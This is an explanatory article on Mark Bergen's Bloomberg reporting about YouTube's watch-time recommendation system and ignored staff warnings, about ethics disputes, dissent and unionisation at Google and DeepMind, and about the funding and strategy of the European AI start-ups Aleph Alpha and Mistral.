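# Mark Bergen's Bloomberg reporting on Google DeepMind and European AI

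## Mark Bergen's career, sources and book on YouTube

Mark Bergen is a senior reporter at Bloomberg News in London. He covers artificial intelligence (AI), defence, and technology in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He also wrote *Like, Comment, Subscribe* (2022), a history of YouTube. For much of his career he has covered Google, which owns YouTube and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind.

Bergen began covering Google in 2015 at Recode, a Silicon Valley news site, and joined Bloomberg in September 2016. Before Recode, he reported on telecoms, technology and media for the advertising trade paper Ad Age and freelanced from Asia for The New York Times, Reuters and others, according to his publisher's profile, Penguin Random House's *Mark Bergen*. He spent more than six years in Bloomberg's San Francisco bureau, a period that included the staff protests at Google, and then moved to London.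 The start-up conference Slush lists his beat there as venture capital, start-ups and technology across the region. Roush (2026) reported in *Bloomberg’s Bergen promoted to senior reporter* that he was promoted in January 2026, with some editing duties and a brief to report in depth on AI and defence.

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when, he later said, many people thought general AI was decades away. Google bought the company in 2014, for $500 million according to Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain*. Google already had its own AI research group, Google Brain, and The Next Web described a rivalry between the two. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, merged them into Google DeepMind. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that the work now needed greater speed and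 simpler decision-making. He ran the merged lab until August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

Bergen's longest study of how Google's managers handle warnings from their own staff is about YouTube, and it focuses on an AI system that achieved the goal its makers set.

### What a Bloomberg company story rests on

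When a source speaks under their own name, readers can check when they worked at the company, what job they held, and what they have said elsewhere. But a named interview is still one person's memory, and former employees remember a company differently from current ones.

An anonymous source is normally someone whose identity the reporter knows but withholds, as the Online News Association points out in *Confidential sources*. Readers then can't judge the source's motive, so news organisations ask their reporters to do it. Reuters' *Standards & Values* instructs staff to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive, and to prefer two sources to one. AP wants the source described as specifically as possible. Bloomberg's rules were once stricter than either. In a memo that ran in Gawker's *Bloomberg Boss Lectures Businessweek Newbies*, Matthew Winkler, then Bloomberg's top editor,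 told staff to avoid negative anonymous quotations and to state how many people had supplied a fact and how they knew it. He accepted "three people familiar with the meeting" but not "GM insiders". Another Bloomberg editor, Susan Goldberg, reminded her staff in a memo published by the trade site Talking Biz News that the house rulebook forbade direct anonymous quotes. Bergen's 2019 investigation of YouTube quotes unnamed people directly, sometimes unflatteringly, so either the rule had loosened by then or his editors made exceptions. Winkler's practice of stating the number of sources did survive, which is useful because a claim from two people familiar with an event deserves more weight than a claim from one.

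Documents record exact wording and dates. An internal email proves what somebody wrote without relying on memory, but it is weak evidence of who read it or acted on it. People who leak documents also choose which ones to leak. When a company replies to a reporter, it states its position and occasionally concedes a fact. If it declines to comment, that is not evidence for or against the claim.

Bloomberg charges for access, and many of Bergen's articles circulate in full only because other outlets reprint them. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, published the full text of his main article on YouTube, Bergen (2019), *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*, online under the same headline but without his name. Outlets that reprint a story may also write their own headline. Fortune carried a Bloomberg report on the DeepMind merger by two of Bergen's colleagues,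 Alba and Love (2023), *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*. The headline presented Google as already behind its rivals, while the first sentence described a move "to keep from falling behind", a milder claim. It is therefore safer to judge a reporter by the text of a reprint than by its headline.

### The billion-hour target

In YouTube's early years, employees chose the videos on its home page by hand. Software gradually took over and ranked videos largely by views, which encouraged cheating. Bergen told Nilay Patel of the technology site The Verge that in 2011 people copied the titles and tags of popular videos, added an enticing still image, and collected clicks from viewers who left within seconds. YouTube also wanted television's advertisers, but each viewer spent only about five minutes a day on the site, compared with four or five hours on American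 television. So in early 2012 it began to rank videos by watch time, the minutes people spent viewing. According to Patel's interview, *Mark Bergen takes us inside the black box*, the stock example inside the company was a lesson on tying a bow tie: a ten-minute video that people watched to the end was worth more than a thirty-second clip.

That was a reasonable answer to clickbait, and Bergen thinks it made better videos easier to find. It also changed what people made. Talking videos were cheap to film and filled time, so gaming, beauty and "alt-right" political channels grew, while Joe Penna, a YouTube star who made minute-long films, became less popular.

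YouTube, then run by Salar Kamangar, set a company-wide goal of one billion hours of viewing a day. Susan Wojcicki took over as chief executive in 2014, when daily viewing was a third of that, and later told the investor John Doerr that the target had given her engineers "a North Star". YouTube reached it in October 2016.

YouTube's recommendation system is the software that chooses what to show each viewer next. From 2015 it used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of data, to predict what each person would go on to watch. In *How YouTube became one of the planet's most influential media businesses* (2022), Bergen told the radio programme Fresh Air that the network found some patterns that its programmers could not see. The Boston radio station WBUR (2019), which had Bergen on as a guest, reported that recommendations accounted for 700 million of the billion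 hours watched each day.

The system could promote outrage without anyone deciding that it should, because its target counted minutes watched, and a minute of a conspiracy video counted the same as a minute of the bow-tie lesson. At a conference, someone asked Paul Covington, a Google engineer who co-wrote a 2016 paper on the system, who chose that target. "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric," he answered, and the engineers then increased it. This is some of the best evidence in the 2019 article because Covington was speaking publicly and by name about his own job.

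### What staff warned of, and how managers responded

YouTube had once handled such material differently. Micah Schaffer, who joined in 2006 and wrote its early content policies, told Bergen about a rise in videos praising anorexia. Moderators put age limits on them, cut them from recommendations or took them down.

By the mid-2010s, several employees wanted YouTube to return to leaving up videos that came close to breaking its rules but not recommending them. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left Google in 2016, proposed this as a third tier between allowed and banned, arguing that "bad actors" quickly learn where a rule's limits are and work right up to them. The proposal reached YouTube's head of policy but went no further. Matthew Mengerink, who arrived in 2015, worried that the recommendation system was feeding people's existing beliefs back to them, including racist ones. Guillaume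 Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, came forward in 2016 with findings that the site was recommending Alex Jones, the conspiracy theorist behind Infowars. A former colleague replied that people were clicking on the videos and asked what anyone could do about it.

Bergen heard two objections to these ideas from several people. The legal objection was that American law shields a platform from liability for what its users post, and YouTube was wary of any step that might weaken that protection. According to one former executive, company lawyers advised staff outside the moderation teams not to look for questionable videos. The claim rests on this one person's account, and because the advice was verbal, there is probably no document to confirm it. The cultural objection was that the audience decides, and a company in Northern California should not influence the result. The company's word for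 holding back legal videos that broke no rules was "un-Googley". This objection is hard to reconcile with the 2012 change, through which YouTube had already helped some kinds of video and hurt others while calling the result the audience's choice.

Bergen later gave Patel a more sympathetic reason for the slowness. Engineers judge a filter by its precision (the share of the videos it catches that it should catch) and its recall (the share of the videos it should catch that it does catch). An imprecise filter at YouTube's size would have hurt many innocent people who lived on their advertising income.

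Some of the episodes that rest on unnamed sources are better supported than others. Two people described an employee who, around early 2018, grouped far-right videos into an invented category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. The experiment is therefore fairly well supported, but there is less evidence that the result reached top executives, since someone familiar with the executive team did not recall seeing it. In February 2018, after a shooting at a school in Parkland, Florida, a video that called the victims actors reached YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting recommendations there to vetted news outlets, and management refused. This account comes from one person, who did not know why management refused.

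A counterexample is the plan Wojcicki took to Pichai in October 2017 to pay video makers according to engagement, whether or not advertisements ran on their work. One person involved thought it would have made Jones one of the best-paid people on the site. Pichai rejected the plan. Two people said he did so partly because he feared it would narrow what viewers saw. If they were right, somebody senior had taken the warning seriously. A third person attributed the decision to the complexity of the payments.

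### What YouTube said in reply

YouTube refused Bergen's requests to interview Wojcicki and other executives and answered through a spokeswoman. She disputed that Wojcicki was inattentive or that engagement came before everything else. She said the company had spent two years on its content problems, made more than 30 policy changes in 2018 and increased the number of people across Google working on content to 10,000.

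YouTube gave less detail about the recommendation system itself. According to the company, a measure called "responsibility" had guided recommendations since 2017 and drew on surveys of viewer satisfaction. The spokeswoman also described a "social responsibility" measure, added in late 2016, whose inputs included shares, likes and dislikes, which are forms of engagement. The company declined to describe either measure more fully, so outsiders could not tell how much the system's target had changed.

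She also said that "generally extreme content does not perform well on the platform". Gizmodo's *YouTube Says ‘Extreme’ Videos Don’t Do Well* called the claim strange, and the invented far-right category is also evidence against it. The claim could still be true of the average extreme video even if a few channels drew enormous audiences, and those were the channels that worried the staff.

YouTube's most telling response came in January 2019, before the article was published, when it created a tier of "borderline content" that could stay on the site but would no longer appear in recommendations. Zunger had proposed this at least two years earlier. The change shows that his proposal was feasible, though it doesn't prove that YouTube originally refused it because of money.

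### How well the account holds up

The 2019 article drew on more than twenty current and recent employees. For the book, Bergen interviewed over 150 people from YouTube and Google, according to NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site, and he told Patel that about a dozen current employees spoke on the record. Wojcicki and Google's founders would not talk to him, and he said Kamangar had not spoken to him either. Wojcicki and Kamangar ran YouTube while it pursued the billion hours, so they appear mostly through other people's accounts, and their reasons for keeping to the target are the least well-documented part of the record.

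Bergen found early employees the most willing to talk, partly because they felt less responsible for YouTube's later troubles and disliked the direction Google had taken the site. That gave them a motive to blame the managers who came after them. But most of the people he interviewed thought YouTube had been good for the world, which makes it unlikely that they simply held a grudge.

Bloomberg published its own nine-point digest of the investigation, which presented some of the findings with more certainty than Bergen had. The digest stated without qualification that Pichai "rejected the plan" and that the far-right category ranked among the most popular. It left out the competing explanations and the person who did not recall the experiment.

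Reviewers mostly did not dispute his facts. One, in an extract on the review site Book Marks, called the book "meticulously reported" but complained that Bergen never says whether YouTube is a net good or a net harm, and that he neglects how Silicon Valley's political uniformity shapes decisions about what to remove. The first complaint is accurate. Bergen told Patel that YouTube's effect on society and politics was still undecided, and his sources could not have settled the question. An engineer can testify to a warning and the answer it got, but not to what viewers came to believe after watching recommended videos. The 2019 article's closest measure of that effect is a figure from Moonshot CVE, a London firm that studies extremism. Fewer than twenty channels spreading falsehoods about vaccines had reached over 170 million viewers. Bloomberg's digest adds that this took a decade, and neither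 version gives the number of viewers who arrived through a recommendation.

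## What staff and insiders revealed about ethics and dissent at Google and DeepMind

In August 2019 Bergen and Giles Turner, a Bloomberg colleague in London, reported that DeepMind had placed Mustafa Suleyman on leave. Suleyman had co-founded the lab with Hassabis and ran its applied division, which looked for practical uses of its research in health, energy and other fields. He also spoke to officials and at events on DeepMind's behalf about the ethical limits AI needed.

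A DeepMind spokeswoman confirmed Suleyman's leave, saying he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years", but gave no reason. He did not answer the reporters' emails. Turner and Bergen (2019), in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*, wrote that the leave came "after controversy over some of the projects he led". That wording gives only the order of events, though it is easy to read as meaning that the controversy caused the leave. Digital Health's *Google DeepMind co-founder placed on leave ‘until end of the year’* (2019) reported that Bloomberg had linked the leave to DeepMind's health work.

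The main controversy was over Streams, an app that helps doctors spot patients at risk of acute kidney injury. In July 2017 Britain's data regulator found that the Royal Free, a London hospital, had illegally given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records. The hospital was legally at fault because it had not told patients how it would use their data, but Suleyman apologised too. The regulator let the app continue on condition that the partners fixed the problems. Digital Health reported that a later peer-reviewed study found the app cut the cost of admitting a patient with acute kidney injury by 17%. In late 2018 Google moved the Streams team into a new division, Google Health, and dropped the DeepMind Health name. Suleyman, who had built the health unit to 100 people, lost day-to-day control of it.

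When he went on leave, the regulator's finding was two years old and the transfer more than six months old, so neither explains the timing well. DeepMind called the decision mutual and expected him back by the end of the year, but in December 2019 he took a policy job at Google instead.

Later reporting pointed to Mustafa Suleyman's treatment of staff. The Wall Street Journal's sources said he had lost most of his management duties after complaints that he bullied people, according to The Standard's *DeepMind co founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*. Insider then reported years of complaints about bullying and public humiliation. According to Tech Brew's summary, *After DeepMind’s cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021), at least two of the incidents reportedly ended in confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. The Journal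 and Insider therefore gave the same explanation, which is much better supported than the one Bloomberg's wording suggested. Bloomberg nevertheless kept the phrase about controversial projects in its 2022 report on his departure, *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Exits Google for VC Firm Greylock*.

If the later accounts are right, the complaints led to Suleyman losing authority over the people who had complained. But DeepMind did not hint at the complaints in its public statement, and Google later made him a vice-president.

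### Two ethics bodies, one with power

The 2019 article also appears to contain a factual error. Turner and Bergen wrote that Suleyman sat on an external panel of experts that Google had created to review ethical questions about AI. The only panel that fits is the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), which Google had announced that March. Kent Walker, the company's head of global affairs, listed its eight members in Walker (2019), *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, and Suleyman was not among them. As an employee of a Google lab, he would also hardly have counted as external.

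The mistake probably came from condensing an earlier Bloomberg story. In the next sentence, Turner and Bergen wrote that Suleyman also served on a smaller internal group that vetted particular projects. Bloomberg had contrasted an external panel with an internal one in an April 2019 story, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around*. The 2019 story opens by describing the external panel in almost the same words as the Suleyman article. The reprint names no reporter, so Bergen's authorship is unconfirmed.

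In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. In response, Google gave up the contract, published AI principles and created an internal group, the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), to rule on difficult cases.

ATEAC could only advise. Google planned to hold four meetings during 2019 and publish a summary of the discussions. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist on the panel, wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the panel was to spend its first meeting, a whole day, looking for weaknesses in a face recognition policy that Google had drafted. She said the company had picked people who were likely to be forceful and critical.

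The council never met. Times Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019) reported that more than 2,400 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 4 April, little more than a week after announcing the council, Google closed it. The company told Piper (2019) of the decision for *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, and Walker added a note to his post saying that ATEAC could not work as intended "in the current environment". The protest was about the panel's membership, but it ended the only one of the two bodies that would have let outsiders see and criticise a draft policy.

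The services ATRC stopped make it easier to judge whether it had "actual power". In a 2021 Reuters article reprinted by the insurance trade site Claims Journal, Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation team, said ATRC had held back new services for reading emotions from faces. ATRC, a group of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers, did so partly because people in different cultures associate facial expressions with different feelings. After that 2020 decision, a committee in Google's cloud business put an existing tool under review. The tool had sorted photographs by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise since 2015, and the committee blocked 13 more emotions that Google had planned to add.

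The same article describes Google turning down a financial company that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers in the cloud business, known inside Google as Lemonaid, voted unanimously against the project because a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. By refusing, Google gave up a chance at a market it thought could be worth billions of dollars a year. The decision is evidence that Google's internal reviews could block deals, but not that ATRC blocked any.

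Bloomberg's headline was fair, judging by one clear ATRC ruling. The account comes from Google officials who had reason to show their committees in a good light, though they gave their names and described specific decisions. Stopping the emotion-reading services before their release was also a milder test than stopping a contract the chief executive wants to sign. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that truly independent and transparent company committees were not realistic, and argued for outside oversight.

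### Closing off the internal documents

Google staff could campaign against particular projects partly because they could read about them. For most of its history, the company let employees read nearly all its internal documents, including strategy plans and project reviews, though not users' data. Programmers used this access to reuse each other's code, while activists searched for signs of controversial work and circulated what they found. Some called the activists' practice "internal journalism", and it helped the campaigns against Project Maven and a censored search engine for China.

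*With Transparency Declining at Google, Internal Conflict Is on the Rise* (Gallagher and Bergen, 2019) described how Google was ending this practice. It draws on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees, and on internal messages that staff shared on condition that Bloomberg not name their writers. On 14 November 2019, Walker argued in the company newsletter that a business of more than 100,000 people could not give everyone full context on everything, and defended limiting access to those who needed it. An engineering manager called his note "arrogant and infantilizing". Two people described a protest tool, built by Google programmers, that automatically emailed Walker whenever a participating employee opened a document.

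Walker also claimed that the rule had existed since Google's early days. That is hard to reconcile with Laszlo Bock, then head of human resources, calling transparency "part of everything we do" in 2015. Pichai had been more candid a few weeks before Walker's note, when he told staff that Google was "genuinely struggling" with "transparency at scale", according to leaked audio quoted in Axios' *Google's culture of transparency is under strain as employees speak out* (2019).

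That November Google fired four engineers, accusing them of systematically searching for colleagues' materials and distributing business information outside their jobs. The engineers said they had been campaigning against Google's work with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and they denied breaking the data rules. Rebecca Rivers said she had simply typed "CBP" and the initials of Google's cloud service into the staff intranet. Laurence Berland admitted looking at colleagues' calendars, but said they were open to staff and that he was checking whether the company was spying on activists. Google maintained that the person who tracked calendars had accessed unauthorised information and made a colleague uncomfortable. *Google Employees Fired Amid Activism Plan Federal Labor Complaint* (Bergen and Eidelson, 2019) reports that the four said they would file a complaint with the US labour board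 alleging illegal retaliation.

Google's spokeswoman told Gallagher and Bergen that the company was not limiting anyone's ability to raise concerns, and that it had to protect user, business and customer information. The second point has some force, because Google was selling cloud services to companies that expected secrecy. Apple and Amazon had also always kept their teams apart. Some Google staff were tired of the protests, and one complained on an internal message board of "a new cycle of outrage every few days". But employees could not raise concerns about projects that were hidden from them. Bruce Hahne, a project manager who had joined in 2005, spoke under his own name of a "climate of fear". Google called such fears unfounded.

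### Timnit Gebru and the language model paper

Timnit Gebru's job at Google was to raise warnings, which YouTube's engineers had mostly done alongside other work. She and Margaret Mitchell led the company's Ethical AI team, which studied the harm that Google's technology might do. In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, told Gebru to either retract a research paper or remove its Google authors' names.

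The paper examined the risks of large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. One concern was that a model trained on sites such as Reddit could learn and repeat the prejudices there. The paper repeatedly discussed BERT, a Google model behind many American search results. Gebru refused to retract it and set out conditions, saying she would find a suitable leaving date if Google could not meet them. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. This account comes from Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, a 2021 article with no confirmed link to Bergen.

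Google has always said Gebru resigned, and she says it fired her. Her description is more accurate, because she had offered to agree on a departure date if talks failed, and Google chose the date without talking to her.

Two weeks later, Eidelson and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, reported on a letter, obtained by Bloomberg, from Gebru's team to Pichai and other managers. The researchers wanted Kacholia removed from their chain of command, apologies from her and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, and an offer for Gebru to return at a higher level. They also asked for a public commitment to academic integrity and said their research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests". The article gives Google's side in one sentence, saying that according to the company Gebru had resigned, and that Pichai had told staff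 he was investigating.

Dean argued that the paper ignored relevant research, including work on reducing bias in language models, and that its authors had not given Google the usual time to review it before submission. Several researchers responded that the company enforced the deadline unevenly. The authors said they had shown the paper to colleagues at Google and others in the field. Even if Dean's criticism was right, it may not have justified a retraction, since conferences have reviewers to deal with missing references.

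Gebru told Bloomberg that when managers did not listen, her team would sometimes "get papers out externally" so that outside attention would bring change inside the company. After her departure, Dean gave Google's lawyers a permanent role in reviewing sensitive research. In February 2021 Google put Marian Croak, a vice-president, in charge of most of its responsible AI work. The next day it fired Mitchell, accusing her of taking business documents and colleagues' private data. A person familiar with the matter said she had been sending herself emails that she and Gebru had exchanged about discrimination. Google replied that hundreds of its people worked on responsible AI and had published more than 200 papers in the previous year. This reply addressed the charge that Google had abandoned the subject, but not the complaint that it would not publish findings it disliked.

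### From Project Maven to the 2026 Pentagon contract

In April 2026, hundreds of Google's AI researchers signed a letter about another proposed military contract, asking Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified US defence work, according to the organisers, who gave the text to Bloomberg. The signatories warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. The letter described the contract negotiations as continuing, and Bloomberg reported on it in *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* on 27 April.

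A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Google signed at 4 p.m. that same Monday (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). If that time is right, the letter can hardly have influenced the decision. Google said it had amended an existing contract to give the Pentagon access to its models through an API, a connection that lets other software use them. Nothing confirms that Bergen wrote either report.

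Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune, in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, that the terms allowed use for "any lawful purpose". By then more than 600 employees had signed the letter, compared with thousands in 2018. After Maven, Google had promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. It removed that promise from its website in February 2025, so staff could no longer hold the company to it.

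Refusing also had clearer consequences. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar deals. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company challenged the order in court. DeepMind union members, however, argued in ZNetwork's *AI workers against the war machine* that Anthropic's refusal to allow domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons showed that Google could offer its staff the same assurances.

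Current and former employees told Nolan that job cuts and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. One DeepMind researcher thought this power had always been indirect. Staff had won by making a controversial project too damaging for Google to continue, and in 2026 the Pentagon had made refusal damaging as well.

### The union campaign at DeepMind

In May 2026 two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's London employees. They wanted Google to stop the US Defense Department and the Israeli military from using its AI, restore its promise on weapons, set up an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

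The CWU said 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted in favour. That is weak evidence of opinion among the roughly 1,000 people the unions hoped to represent. Google pointed out that there had been no general vote.

On 20 May Google turned down voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) presented this as a historic first, while Muvija M's *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) led with the rejection, and both descriptions are true. The talks were initially limited to 20 working days, which the parties could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body, to impose recognition.

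The unions still lacked recognition on 1 December 2026. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that a ballot of about 1,200 London staff was due soon and that organisers hoped more than half would vote. The article is sympathetic to the campaign and relies on two anonymous organisers and Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned in October over the military contracts. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that in November, after a change in the law, Google also agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices. That gave Prospect access to employees but did not settle the CWU and Unite request.

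Staff were meanwhile trying to change a contract clause that barred them from criticising DeepMind, even after they left. Google said it did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees and had begun removing it from new contracts, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which relayed a Washington Post report. One employee replied that an unenforceable clause could only be meant to intimidate people. By December Google was considering changes to existing contracts too, Steinhorn reported. The clause gives former employees a reason to stay anonymous or say nothing, which affects what reporters can learn.

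Even if the unions win the ballot, they may not get a say over military work. In May a DeepMind spokesperson described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", in a statement quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The organisers say management now argues that the law limits negotiations to such matters and excludes the choice of contracts and technologies.

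## What company documents and interviews revealed about European AI start-ups

Google employees supplied most of the evidence about how managers there treated warnings. For his articles on European AI start-ups, Bergen relied more on founders, investors and financial documents. These are good sources on a company's money and strategy, but founders and investors have less reason to discuss what its engineers worry about, so the articles cover those worries less.

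Some of these start-ups were national champions, companies that a government promotes as its country's contender in an important industry. The German parliament's digital committee asked Jonas Andrulis, founder of the Heidelberg start-up Aleph Alpha, how Germany could avoid becoming a mere buyer of foreign AI. The committee noted that almost three-quarters of large AI models came from the United States and another 15% from China. *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, his written statement for a hearing on generative AI, includes the question.

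### Aleph Alpha's $500 million

Veterans of Apple and Deloitte founded Aleph Alpha in 2019 and promised to uphold "European values" such as transparency, autonomy and regulatory compliance. In April 2022 the company released Luminous, a model that handled text and images in five languages. ChatGPT came out seven months later. Germany wanted its own contender, and Andrulis was soon meeting Chancellor Olaf Scholz frequently. *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024) described what happened next.

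In November 2023 Andrulis and Robert Habeck, the economy minister, announced together that Aleph Alpha had raised more than $500 million from backers including SAP and Bosch. The company had about 60 employees. The business newspaper Handelsblatt put Andrulis on its cover and told readers that all of Europe should hope he succeeded. Ludwig Ensthaler, his first investor, wondered if the headline was a joke.

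Only a small part of the money bought shares. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation, set up by the billionaire behind the Lidl and Kaufland supermarkets, gave €300 million as a ten-year research grant. Investors paid €110 million for equity, meaning part-ownership of the company. The rest consisted of revenue guarantees from those investors. At $1.08 to the euro, $500 million is about €463 million, which gives this split:

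| Component | € million | $ million | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | 300 | 324 | 65% |
| Equity | 110 | 119 | 24% |
| Revenue guarantees (remainder) | 53 | 57 | 11% |

Since Aleph Alpha announced "more than" $500 million, equity made up at most 24% of the total. A start-up can spend equity on whatever it thinks will help it compete. A grant pays for research, and €300 million over ten years averages only €30 million a year. A revenue guarantee is a promise of future sales, so Aleph Alpha presumably had to deliver something before it was paid. A month later Mistral, a start-up in Paris, raised €385 million, three and a half times as much as Aleph Alpha raised in equity.

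Aleph Alpha confirmed this structure only much later. It never disclosed a valuation, and some outsiders suspected it of exaggerating its size. Andre Retterath, who chaired its board, replied that the unusual structure made a valuation hard to calculate. He called the deal "the most attractive" he had seen in generative AI. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, estimated that Aleph Alpha was worth $490 million before September 2024, less than it had announced raising in a single funding round. The institute valued Mistral at about $6.3 billion.

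### Missed sales and a new strategy

Aleph Alpha projected sales of €5.9 million for 2023 but made just under €1 million. Documents seen by Bloomberg show that it then told investors to expect €20 million in 2024 and €70 million in 2025. By September 2024 it had about €20 million in annual recurring revenue, according to two people familiar with its finances. That measure projects current contracts over a full year, so the company would not necessarily take in €20 million during 2024.

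Andrulis declined to discuss the figures but said the company was on track to beat its targets for the year. He said it had 30 to 40 customers and did 90 to 95% of its business in Germany.

Shortly before the article appeared, Aleph Alpha had announced a strategy built around PhariaAI, software that helps companies and governments use AI models from any supplier. It still planned to develop large language models but no longer tried to outperform OpenAI or Meta. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen, citing the consolidation of the industry and the cost of computing. That cost is a good reason to stop competing with OpenAI, but it hardly explains why the company missed a sales target of €5.9 million. People close to the company said it made decisions slowly and struggled with the pressures of being a national champion. Andrulis conceded that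 he wanted it to move faster but maintained that it was "a step ahead" of its rivals in finding a business model.

Aleph Alpha's national status brought it money and customers but also seems to have narrowed its market. Two people who had worked there said Andrulis concentrated on German businesses and agencies even though some colleagues wanted to expand abroad. He answered that the company planned to expand, but "we cannot disappoint our German partners". The research firm IDC expected German-speaking countries to account for less than a third of Europe's spending on computing and software.

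People familiar with the plans also said that Aleph Alpha had turned down money from the chipmaker Intel. Andrulis declined to discuss Intel, but said he preferred a deal that did not oblige him to buy computing from an investor, and that his backers imposed no "strategic limitations". Later reporting casts doubt on his claim about the backers. According to heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*, the magazine Wirtschaftswoche found that the Schwarz Group and Bosch received vetoes on certain issues when they invested.

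People familiar with the matter told Bergen that investors had considered replacing Andrulis, while Retterath said the directors had not. This disagreement is harder to settle than the previous one because both statements could be true, since investors can discuss a change without bringing it to the board.

Fortune reprinted the article under a headline calling Aleph Alpha "Europe's best hope". Bergen used similar words to describe the company's reputation in late 2023, but his next paragraph began "Now, it's exiting that race." Anyone who read only the headline would have understood the opposite of his main finding. He ended with a government system in Baden-Württemberg, Aleph Alpha's home state, that ran partly on the company's model and partly on one from Mistral.

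### Mistral's adviser

In January 2025 Benoit Berthelot and Bergen wrote that Europe had several plausible competitors to OpenAI and Google until recently, but now had only Mistral. Their article, *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive*, profiled Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, who ran the French health insurer Alan and sat on Mistral's board.

In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, Samuelian-Werve worried that Europe would miss out on AI as it had on the internet. He gave the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel a two-page proposal for a non-profit AI organisation backed by the French state. He then joined Arthur Mensch and two AI engineers from Meta, and the group dropped the non-profit idea. Mistral launched as a company in early 2023, with Mensch as chief executive. Samuelian-Werve became an adviser and major shareholder, alongside Cédric O, a former minister under President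 Emmanuel Macron. Berthelot and Bergen do not explain why the group changed its mind, but a non-profit has no shares to sell, and by 2024 investors valued Mistral at €5.8 billion.

Several people briefed on the plans said Mistral had held talks with Meta and Apple about possible partnerships. Venture capitalists were speculating that one of the American companies would buy it. Samuelian-Werve vehemently denied this, and Mensch said at the World Economic Forum that Mistral was not for sale and was working towards a stock market listing. Neither denial contradicts the reported partnership talks, on which Mistral and Meta declined to comment.

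Mistral had never published its revenue or customer numbers. At Alan, Samuelian-Werve shared even salaries with the whole staff. He acknowledged the difference and said that a company that communicates very little "makes people start to tell stories".

Mistral was withholding its revenue, but a later figure allows a rough estimate. In *Mistral*, a short profile for TIME, Ostrovsky (2026) put the company's annualised revenue at $400 million in early 2026, roughly twenty times the level of a year before. That implies about $20 million around the time of the Bloomberg profile, close to what Aleph Alpha's insiders had reported for their company a few months earlier. If so, investors probably valued Mistral so much more highly than Aleph Alpha because of its models and prospects, not its revenue.

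The profile's praise for Samuelian-Werve deserves some skepticism because six of the seven outsiders it quotes by name had invested in Mistral or Alan or worked for firms that had. These sources had a financial interest in his reputation, though their accounts are useful on how he found investors and customers.

### Where the two companies stood in late 2026

The profile now looks too pessimistic about Mistral's sales. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry signed an agreement to use Mistral's models on national infrastructure, Ostrovsky reported. In September the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, over three times the figure in the profile. It had more than 125 large companies as customers, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

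Mistral had remained independent, though some of its funding came from outside Europe. South Korea's Samsung led the September round, and Nvidia and several American venture capital firms also took part. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round.

Aleph Alpha was losing its independence. Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in October 2025, and managers close to the Schwarz Group took over, according to heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha*. Aleph Alpha said he would become chairman. By January 2026 he had given up that role too, and the company planned to cut 50 of its 350 jobs, according to Eurofound, an EU agency.

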